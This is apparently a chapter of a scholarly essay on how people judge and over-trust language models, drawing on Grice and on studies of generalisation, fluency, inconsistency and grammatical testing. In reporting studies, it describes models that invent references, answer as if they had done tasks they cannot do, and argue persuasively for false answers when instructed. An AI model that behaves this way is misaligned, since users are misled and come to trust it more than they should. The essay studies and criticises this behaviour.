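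### What listeners read into an answer

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argues that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that stage. Grice calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into four kinds of maxim. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (*quantity*), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (*quality*), be relevant (*relation*), and be clear (*manner*). The same expectations hold outside conversation. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect salt.

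These expectations let people understand more than a speaker's words mean. In one of Grice's examples, a man asks how a friend is getting on at his new job in a bank, and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The man assumes the remark about prison has a point and looks for it, perhaps concluding that the friend is easily tempted.

People who read a model's answers in this way also draw conclusions from what is missing. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the only risk in the answer is an upset stomach. From a pharmacist, that answer would suggest there was no worse risk, because a cooperative pharmacist would have mentioned it. But ibuprofen can make some of these tablets less effective. If a model sometimes leaves out such warnings, its answer can give the user a false belief even when every sentence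 is true.

Grice also describes how speakers fail to follow the maxims. They may quietly violate one, which is liable to mislead the listener, or opt out by making it plain that they will not cooperate. Sometimes two maxims clash, as when a full answer would require more evidence than the speaker has. A careful speaker then gives a vaguer answer, from which the listener can infer that he doesn't know more. An exact page number suggests that a person looked it up, but in a language model's answer it may only be a likely continuation of the text. A model's refusal to answer resembles opting out, while a reference it invents can mislead the reader in the same way as a quiet violation.

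### Whether a model can be party to the convention

Under Lewis's conditions, a language model can be party to the convention only if it has beliefs, reasons and preferences, or something that plays the same part, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Even if it doesn't, its output largely fits the convention, because developers trained the model on the writing of people who were mostly party to it. When a model writes "left", the word means left, but the model may lack a speaker's reason for using it. The stranger says "left" because he believes that the station is there and wants the visitor to find it, while the model's output contains the word because training made it likely in that position.

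Users might instead be trusting the company behind the model, as people who trust a railway timetable trust the railway that printed it. The comparison only partly holds, because someone at the railway is supposed to have checked the departure times, while nobody at the company has read the answer a user receives. The company can vouch for how it built and tested the model, but not for each answer.

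Perhaps users need only regular behaviour, not a convention. Grice considers a similar possibility for people. He writes that a "dull" but adequate explanation of why they follow the maxims is that they learned to as children and have kept the habit. Breaking it would also take effort, he says, since telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. But he also wanted to show that following the maxims is reasonable. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, but this did not fit quarrels or letters. He then suggested that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation has an interest in exchanges that follow the maxims, though he was not certain he could establish this.

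In principle, a user can forecast a model's answers from an observed regularity alone, just as Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his walk without any agreement with him. But the user also needs to know how far the regularity extends, and a human speaker's reasons help to show that. A pharmacist who wants to be truthful will try to be truthful about a drug nobody has asked her about before, or will admit that she doesn't know it. A model's good record on common drugs gives much weaker grounds for expecting either. Grice's remark that telling the truth is easier than inventing lies does not apply to a model either, because a false sentence takes it about as much computing as a true one of the same length. The user therefore has to judge for herself whether the model's record is a good guide to its answers on new questions.

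### How people generalise from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer some question x correctly. This is their *prior belief*, b(x | f), where f is the model. They then saw how the model had answered another question, x′, and could revise their estimate. The revised estimate is the *posterior belief*, b(x | x′, f), and the change is

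Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The human generalisation function is the rule by which people update their beliefs about a model's abilities after seeing one of its answers. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident about its elementary maths but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

The survey used questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections and produced 18,972 examples. One collection covers school, university and professional subjects, and the other contains puzzles chosen because earlier models did poorly on them. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. Respondents knew that the answers came from language models, but not which ones.

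For most randomly chosen pairs, the answer to one question did not change people's belief about the other. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To find pairs that did change beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the responses collected so far. They used its predictions to choose most of the pairs for the next stage of the survey.

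BERT became fairly good at predicting people's reactions. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the observed answer was correct was right 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in a regular way that depends on what the questions are about.

People were also more likely to revise a belief after a mistake than after a success. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict revisions for 10,000 random pairs of questions, and the average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after an incorrect answer to the observed question and 0.32 after a correct one. This seems to be partly because of how people think about difficulty. For example, a correct answer to a simple question about colours was unlikely to change anyone's belief about a complex chemistry question,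 but a wrong answer was more likely to. Some respondents gave similar reasons. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question", and another that a question "is just math, it should know".

That is a reasonable way to judge a person, who usually learns easy things before hard ones. It works for a model only if the same things are hard for the model.

### When a stronger model does worse in use

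How well a model performs in practice depends on its abilities and on which questions people give it. If t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model answers question x correctly and 0 when it does not, and h(x | f) is the share of use that people give to that question, then the model's performance in use is

Σₓ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

A model that can answer every question a weaker model can, and more, can still do worse in use, because people may respond to its greater ability by asking it questions it cannot answer. On a benchmark it never scores lower than the weaker model, because the questions are fixed.

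Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier and which students learn first. Suppose there are ten questions in each subject. A user correctly sees that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it only those ten questions, and it gets them all right. She sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all 30 questions. It gets 20 right, a success rate of 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

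The stronger model still gave her twice as many right answers, but she may be worse off, depending on how much harm its mistakes do. If each right answer earns one point and an unasked question earns nothing, the weaker model earns her ten points. The stronger one earns 20 minus the points lost for ten mistakes, so it is the worse choice whenever a mistake loses more than one point. If she had known about the gap, she could have used the stronger model for only two subjects and got all 20 answers right, so her loss comes entirely from wrongly predicting where it would do well.

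Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one can do everything the other can, as long as the stronger one fails at something and the weaker one succeeds at something. The proof uses a hypothetical user who gives the stronger model a question it gets wrong and the weaker model a question it gets right. It shows that a better model can do worse in use, but not how often this happens.

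### How costly mistakes change the ranking

To find out whether real models suffer from this, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with people's expectations. They scored each expectation by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the posterior belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then averaged the scores over 500 sampled pairs and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only if she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 this threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The table shows four of the eight models.

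| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

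The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because all eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. Scores at that threshold depend almost entirely on what people believe about the questions a model gets wrong. The scores imply that people gave GPT-4 an average chance of about 62% of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca about 61%, a difference that matters little in practice.

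At high thresholds, the score is also lower for better models, even when people judge them correctly. If someone knows that a model gets 80% of questions right but can't tell which ones, her beliefs would score about 0.22 at the 99% threshold. An equally well-informed person would score about 0.60 for a model that gets only 40% right. The formula in effect treats a belief of 80% as a partial decision to rely on the model, although anyone with a 99% threshold would not rely on it at all.

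The researchers used BERT to estimate these beliefs, partly from averages over many questions, because the survey could not cover every combination of questions. The averaging may hide some of people's ability to tell which questions are hard for a model. All eight models are now old, so the ranking does not show how current ones compare.

The 62% estimate is more worrying than the ranking. If it is roughly right, people would, on average, have expected a correct answer to the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

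A smaller experiment in the same study measured people's beliefs directly instead of using a stand-in. It used school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles, answered by language models and by 15 people. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. They saw one answer and then estimated the chance that the same person or model would get another question right. The more confident they were about a person, the more often that person was right. For language models, the link between confidence and performance was less clear.

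The respondents didn't know whose answers they were judging, so they could hardly have judged people and machines by different rules. The same habits of judgement apparently worked better for people. This is only modest evidence, since it covers two subjects and 585 pairs of questions, but it tests the central claim more directly than the ranking of eight models does.

### Errors on easy tasks

In the survey, seeing Llama-2 (70B) answer one question correctly sometimes made people more confident about another question that it then failed. The model correctly calculated the share of extra income that people spend, but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, but failed an almost identical puzzle with different starting positions. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but failed when asked which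 of two actions was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games for skipping school. The researchers chose these examples from a single old model to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures were.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and compared the results with how hard people found the questions. On average, the models did better on questions that people found easier, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to the models' accuracy. But at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the models made some mistakes and people could not be counted on to notice them.

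This partly supports the people in Vafa and colleagues' survey, who were right to expect fewer mistakes on easier questions. They were wrong only if they assumed that answers to easy questions did not need checking. If a model makes far more errors in complicated dose calculations than in simple ones, a nurse who checks only the complicated ones would catch most of its errors but miss any in the simple ones.

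Lexin Zhou and colleagues also found that early models often avoided a question, while larger models with more training to follow instructions much more often gave a plausible but wrong answer. In Grice's terms, the larger models opted out less and quietly violated maxims more. An evasive reply is of little use to the person who asked, but it at least shows her that the model may not be able to answer the question.

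### Fluency and warmth as cues

Between people, fluent use of a subject's vocabulary is often real evidence of knowledge. Someone who talks easily about escrow accounts has probably dealt with them. Suppose that an adviser is right 70% of the time, and speaks fluently in 90% of her right answers but only 30% of her wrong ones, because she hesitates when she is unsure. A client who hears a fluent answer can then raise his estimate that it is right from 70% to about 88%:

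(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.88

Suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time, but writes fluently in 99% of both its right and its wrong answers. The same calculation gives a 70% chance that a fluent answer is right, so fluency doesn't help the client judge whether to trust it. These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that models write grammatically much more reliably than they get things right. A client who applies the rule he learned from human advisers will be too confident in nearly every answer.

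Some users judge whether an answer is correct by its wording. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said she could sometimes tell an answer was incorrect because "that was a weird way to say it". Odd phrasing may well be a warning sign, but users who rely on it may trust a wrong answer because it is worded naturally.

Friendliness is another cue, although it seems to have little direct effect on reliance. In *REL-A.I.*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with several simulated AI agents. For each question, players saw only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I believe the answer is", without the answer. They could rely on the agent, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later and score nothing. In one experiment with 50 participants, two agents were identical except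 that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by an average of 33% and of its competence by 8%. People relied on the agent 1.7% more, a small but statistically significant increase. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect on reliance, at 2.9%, while "I'm here to help" had almost none. The remark "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" raised perceived competence by 15%, although it gives no evidence that the agent knows geography.

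When Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues analysed perceived warmth, competence and humanlikeness together, competence had the strongest link with reliance. They also grouped people by how the greetings had changed their view of the agent, and reliance differed by 30% depending on how competent people found it. These results don't prove that seeing an agent as competent makes people rely on it. Participants rated the agent after the game, so those who had relied on it more may have rated it more highly as a result. The agent's manner was also unusually important because its answers were hidden, so participants couldn't judge whether an answer looked plausible, as a real user could.

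People also relied about 10% more on the agents when a question involved calculation, even though the agents expressed the same confidence on every subject. They may have been thinking of calculators and spreadsheets, which almost never get a sum wrong. The same idea apparently led the respondent in Vafa and colleagues' study to expect a model to know something because it was "just math." Experience with older machines can mislead people as much as experience with other speakers does, since a model that predicts text isn't guaranteed to do arithmetic correctly.

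### Whether experience improves these expectations

People might learn to judge models better by using them. Vafa and colleagues thought the generalisation function could change as people came to understand models, and recommended collecting new data over time. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt that ordinary use is enough, but they do not directly measure how people's forecasts change over months or years.

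People notice mistakes mainly in subjects they already know. Most participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar topics. Several also had views about where it failed, such as on highly specific or technical questions. These are self-reports, so they leave out any errors the participants missed. A historian who uses a model for both history and tax advice may learn how reliable it is on history but have to guess how reliable it is on tax.

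People also take a long time to discover rare errors through experience. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who carefully checks 20 answers has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. She will then not have seen a visible mistake, which is the evidence people are most likely to learn from.

A model's reply partly determines whether users learn from a failed request. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset in which people asked for things the model could not do. The model responded in one of five ways: it refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user to a different task, replied as if it had complied, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. If a user asks a model to run a program when it can only write text, she learns something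 from a refusal, but invented results may make her more confident than before.

One user in these conversations changed his request after the model reported a limitation, while another insisted that the model could do what it had declined to do. In most cases, the transcripts could not show what users had learned, because someone who stops writing may have what he wanted or may have given up.

Heavy users do not necessarily base their expectations on a model's record either. *Beyond Tools* (2025) interviewed such users, including a man who considered his own social understanding below average and relied on language models for social decisions. He believed that training on vast amounts of data would make their answers at least as good as an average person's. He inferred this from how models are trained, not from how often their advice had worked. He also treated the average as a minimum, though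 a model whose advice was average overall could still sometimes give terrible advice.

Asking a model to explain itself may not help people predict its answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

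Accuracy depended much more on how the follow-up question differed from the original. People predicted the model's answer about 80% of the time when the follow-up changed only a word or a degree. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at yes-or-no answers. They apparently had a misleading idea of how GPT-4 would respond to a changed assumption.

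Newer models make fewer mistakes, so it is safer on average to expect a right answer from them. But their performance does not necessarily vary less from task to task. In the 2026 tests with changing requests, for example, GPT-5.5 lost far more accuracy on school maths than on software repairs. A person who judged difficulty by human standards would have expected a smaller loss on school maths.

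## How people respond to inconsistent answers

People who can't predict where a model will fail may still notice a failure when they read the answer, if the answer contains some sign of it. Suppose a traveller asks whether she needs a visa to change planes in Toronto, and the model wrongly answers that she doesn't. The answer might contradict itself, for example by later listing the documents she must bring for the visa. It might be coherent, but the model would give the opposite answer if she asked again. Or the model might give the same wrong answer every time.

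An answer that contradicts itself gives the reader a reason to doubt it as she reads. An answer from a model that wavers between responses looks the same to her as one from a model that always makes the same mistake, and neither gives her a reason for doubt. If she asks again, she may discover that the model wavers, but if it always makes the same mistake, the second answer will seem to confirm the first.

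### Contradictions within an answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in nine of those the person's final answer was also wrong. Participants' average confidence in these nine answers was 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a correct response.

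Some participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One got answers stating that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. Another, who wanted to know whether Tesla had launched its first car before Dropbox was founded, saw the car's launch date change from 2008 to 2006. This participant asked three more rounds of questions and got the answer right.

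The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one prepared response per question from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and participants never learned which ones. Some responses included an explanation, and some included links to sources. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly.

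Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third called the platypus the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which don't either.

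Participants agreed with a wrong answer in 83.3% of cases when its explanation was coherent and in 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one was right, and accuracy was therefore 16.7% and 30.3% respectively.

Most people still accepted an answer that contradicted itself. They also rated contradictory explanations almost as highly as coherent ones for how well they justified the answer (5.13 versus 5.59 out of 7). When a wrong answer came with no explanation, participants agreed with it about 73% of the time. A contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without lowering agreement much further.

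It is unclear why so many people went along with these answers. Some may have missed the contradiction, although the responses were under 180 words and the researchers expected most people to notice it. Others may have noticed it but had no better idea of the answer. Nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in responses that ChatGPT had written for the experiment, rather than planting them. The comparison is therefore between three questions and nine others, and people may have found those three wrong answers less plausible even without the contradictions. Each contradiction also revealed the right answer, whereas many other contradictions show only that something is wrong. For example, someone who noticed the figures for skin and lungs knew which was higher. None of the 12 explanations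 for correct answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have made people less likely to accept a right answer.

What people believe about language models may affect how they treat a contradiction. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built on this experiment with 604 participants. Some first watched a video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The video made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Perhaps viewers who thought of the model as a machine were less willing to excuse its contradictions as they might excuse a person who misspoke.

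### Several answers side by side

Most inconsistency appears only when a model answers the same question more than once, and a chat window normally shows one answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see more than one. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. ChatGPT wrote the original passages, and the researchers edited them to have the same structure and differ mainly in the country named. They divided participants evenly among all 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages.

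Participants whose passages disagreed rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjustment for other differences between the groups. It is less certain whether disagreement affected comprehension. Participants answered three questions about what they had read, and average scores were similar whether or not the passages disagreed. Disagreement raised scores only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages and which passage came first, and only among people who read two passages rather than three. Scores were also higher when more of the passages were correct, so they probably reflected in part whether people learned the correct information, as well as how carefully they read.

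The study also recorded how many people switched from their first answer to the one in most of the passages. The table combines the study's groups. Its middle column includes people who saw only one passage, and its last column covers people who saw three passages, one of which disagreed with the other two.

| First answer | Switched when all passages agreed | Switched when passages disagreed |
|---|---|---|
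| Wrong, but most passages were right | 36 of 38 | 27 of 38 |
| Right, but most passages were wrong | 18 of 19 | 11 of 16 |

About 95% of people adopted the passages' answer when the passages agreed, and about 70% adopted the majority answer when they disagreed, whether or not that answer was right. Disagreement made people more sceptical but no better at judging which answers to doubt. As a result, some people kept a right answer they would otherwise have dropped, and others kept a wrong one. The groups were small and the results come from a single question. Because the question was part of a reading test, some participants may have been reporting what the passages said rather than what they believed.

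Disagreement between the passages made some participants think. One wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". But participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so some went by what they already knew, and others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. Fluency was a poor guide, because ChatGPT had written both the right and the wrong passages.

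In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people ten GPT-4 answers to the same question, as well as a single answer for comparison. Seeing ten answers instead of one had no statistically significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the model, although a study this small could easily miss an effect. In interviews, some participants said they took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy. One of them also thought differing answers made the model seem knowledgeable, because it could offer more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

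### Errors that stay the same

One question in that study shows that agreement can be misleading. It asks which of three people from different families has an elder brother. Keira, the eldest child in her family, has a brother, and so does Clarissa, the youngest in hers. Olive is also a youngest child, but she has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses that Swoopes and her colleagues printed start by naming Keira, so a reader who took the majority answer would have been wrong. Current models should find this puzzle easy, but the majority answer can still be wrong on any question where a model usually makes the same mistake.

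Asking a model again can raise people's confidence without improving accuracy. In the second part of their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues invited participants to question ChatGPT further about the same three problems. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

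A user needs information from somewhere else to discover an error that never varies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) measured how much difference this information makes. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

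Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how often they adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce people's reliance on the adviser. In these two experiments, participants had been very unsure of their answer to the fifth question, so many might have changed it anyway. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each participant had answered correctly with great confidence, and on that question the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, an adviser that had always been right until then persuaded 67% of people, and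 one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even without feedback, people resisted some of the falsehoods. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards they correctly judged that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes. Yet on the fifth question they relied on it as much as on the always-right one. Apparently they could reject a claim that conflicted with something they felt sure of, but without confirmation that the adviser had been wrong, they didn't rely on it less later.

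When a model repeats one wrong answer, nothing in the conversation confirms that there is an error. A user has the same difficulty with an adviser that is wrong about every question, although the two cases differ.

The experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary assistant's mistakes would be. The researchers instructed the model to argue as effectively as it could for its assigned answer, and allowed it to invent facts. An ordinary assistant might mention a doubt, or concede when a user objects. On the other hand, participants had read a warning that the adviser might sometimes be wrong, and the warning did not protect them much.

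### Trust after a visible mistake

People seem to trust language models a good deal at first and lose some of that trust when they learn of mistakes. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which they had. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a person's 50% of the time. All participants received feedback, and by the last question GPT-5 persuaded 90% of those for whom it had always been right and 55% of those for whom it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so an adviser's record made little difference.

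People may have treated a machine's past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour than a person's. But the human advisers also gave worse explanations. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, and a bad explanation can undo the trust earned by a good record.

Older research on computer advice found two opposite tendencies. A 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues is a standard reference for "algorithm aversion", where people trust a computer less than is rational. A 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues describes "algorithm appreciation", where people trust it too readily. The participants who talked to GPT-5 showed something of each, trusting it highly at first and much less after it made errors. This loss of trust was not necessarily an overreaction, because an adviser that is right half the time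 on questions with two possible answers is no better than random guessing.

In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their experiences with invented facts had not affected their trust in language models, while 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, since someone who never trusted a model with legal questions has no reason to trust it less when it invents a court case. Several participants said that their trust depended on how much was at stake. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known before the survey that models invent facts, and probably lost trust when they read an example in it.

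It is less clear whether trust in a language model recovers. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and most of the closest evidence comes from studies of robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust fell sharply after a robot violated it. By the end of the experiment, trust had nearly returned to its earlier level among people who had heard an explanation from the robot (an average score of 7.89), but had only partly recovered among the rest (6.21). *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested apologies after a robot failed in construction-style tasks. An apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable, and they became less willing to give it work after as few as two errors.

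According to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises stop restoring trust as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise damages trust more than failing again after a simpler attempt at repair. If this carries over to chat assistants, a model that invents a reference, promises to check properly and then invents another will lose more trust than one that only corrected the first mistake before repeating it.

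For trust to be calibrated, it should recover only when the model has become more reliable or the user had overreacted. An apology is not evidence of either. If a model apologises for inventing a reference but is just as likely to invent another, a user who trusts it as much as before is trusting it too much.

### Whether inconsistency protects users

Some researchers see inconsistency as useful. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers should reveal it to users as a sign of a model's limits instead of treating it only as a defect. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions in an answer. The reasoning is that contradictions prompt people to check for errors they would otherwise have no reason to suspect.

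The conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded give this view some support. GPT-4.5, the model in their first three experiments, occasionally abandoned the position it was supposed to defend. In 118 of these 119 cases, the position was false. People could see these reversals and understood what they meant. When the model gave way to someone who had disagreed with it at the start, it persuaded that person only 8% of the time, compared with 71% when it held firm.

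Inconsistency protects people from trusting wrong answers only if it meets three conditions. First, people must see it, so a disagreement between an answer they received and one they never asked for doesn't help them. Second, they must understand it as a sign of possible error. One participant instead thought that differing answers made the model look knowledgeable. Third, it must be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. If a tenth of right answers and a tenth of wrong ones contained a contradiction, readers who lost trust because of it would reject right and wrong answers at the same rate.

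Even a contradiction that appears only in wrong answers may not help much, because most wrong answers may not contain one. In Kim and colleagues' materials, a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of those for right answers did. Suppose the same held for a model that is right 80% of the time. Any answer with a contradiction would be wrong, but an answer without one would be right only about 84% of the time:

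0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75) ≈ 0.84

A reader who checked only the contradictory answers would miss three quarters of the errors. In the experiment, participants agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation. If none of those explanations had contradicted itself, and agreement had been 83.3% throughout, participants would have agreed with about one more of every 30 wrong answers.

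Prompting people to check an answer helps only if they then check it. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the source links that Theta provided. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, but even they usually ended up with the wrong answer.

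### More consistency without more accuracy

A developer could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Lee and Park's prompt greatly reduced how often models reversed their decisions, but Lee and Park did not claim that the decisions were better. Greater consistency without greater accuracy could increase overreliance.

It could remove contradictions that would have warned readers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that people would then accept more of the wrong answers, although the comparison rests on three questions. It could also make agreement between answers less informative. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every yes-or-no question and its errors are independent from one run to the next. If a user asks twice and gets the same answer, it is right about 94% of the time:

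0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

Suppose an update makes the model give the same answer every time it is asked a given question, while 80% of its answers are still right. Two answers to the same question will then always agree, but they will be right only 80% of the time. A user who had learned to treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right would be too confident after the update.

The switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment comes close to a real example of a model becoming more consistent without becoming more truthful. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had given way in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was defending a false answer, which sometimes exposed its errors. Yet when GPT-5 defended a false answer, it made false statements in 96% of conversations, about as often as GPT-4.5. Both models had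 been instructed to argue for falsehoods, however, so GPT-5's consistency may only mean that it was better at following instructions.

This comparison cannot show how much overreliance the change caused, because the participants and procedure also changed. None of these studies made a model more consistent while keeping its accuracy the same and then measured how much people relied on it. Most of the evidence suggests that such a change would increase overreliance, but without such a study, the evidence is indirect.

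The effect probably depends on whether users find out when the model was wrong. With feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study relied less on an adviser that was always wrong than on one that was wrong half the time, but the study had so few participants that the difference could be due to chance. Users who find out can learn to correct for a consistent error, as the cook did with American pints. But someone who asks for career advice may not learn for years whether it was good, and someone who asks about a disputed point of history may never find out. If a developer removes the contradictions from the model's answers, these users will need some other sign that an answer is uncertain, such as a stated level of confidence.

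## How linguistic competence is tested

A person could read hundreds of letters written by a model without seeing the one construction it gets wrong, so competence testers present such constructions deliberately. They compare the probabilities the model gives to an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, check whether its answers are consistent, or alter something inside the model and see how the output changes.

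### Pairs of sentences

The best-known test for English is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a set of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

A program generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts, using templates written by linguists. To check the answer key, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the key on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed with it 88.6% of the time.

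The best of the four models tested, GPT-2, scored 81.5%. Random guessing would score 50%, so if GPT-2 reliably chose correctly on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it was reliable on about 63% of them. The 81.5% is an average, and scores varied widely between constructions. The table includes a 5-gram model, a much simpler program that relies on how often sequences of up to five words occur.

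| Construction | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of words such as "herself" | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Agreement of verb and subject | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Placement of words such as "ever" | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Restrictions on forming questions | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

GPT-2 is far behind current models, but the table shows why one overall score is a poor guide. Someone who had seen GPT-2 use "herself" correctly every time would have overestimated how well it handled questions.

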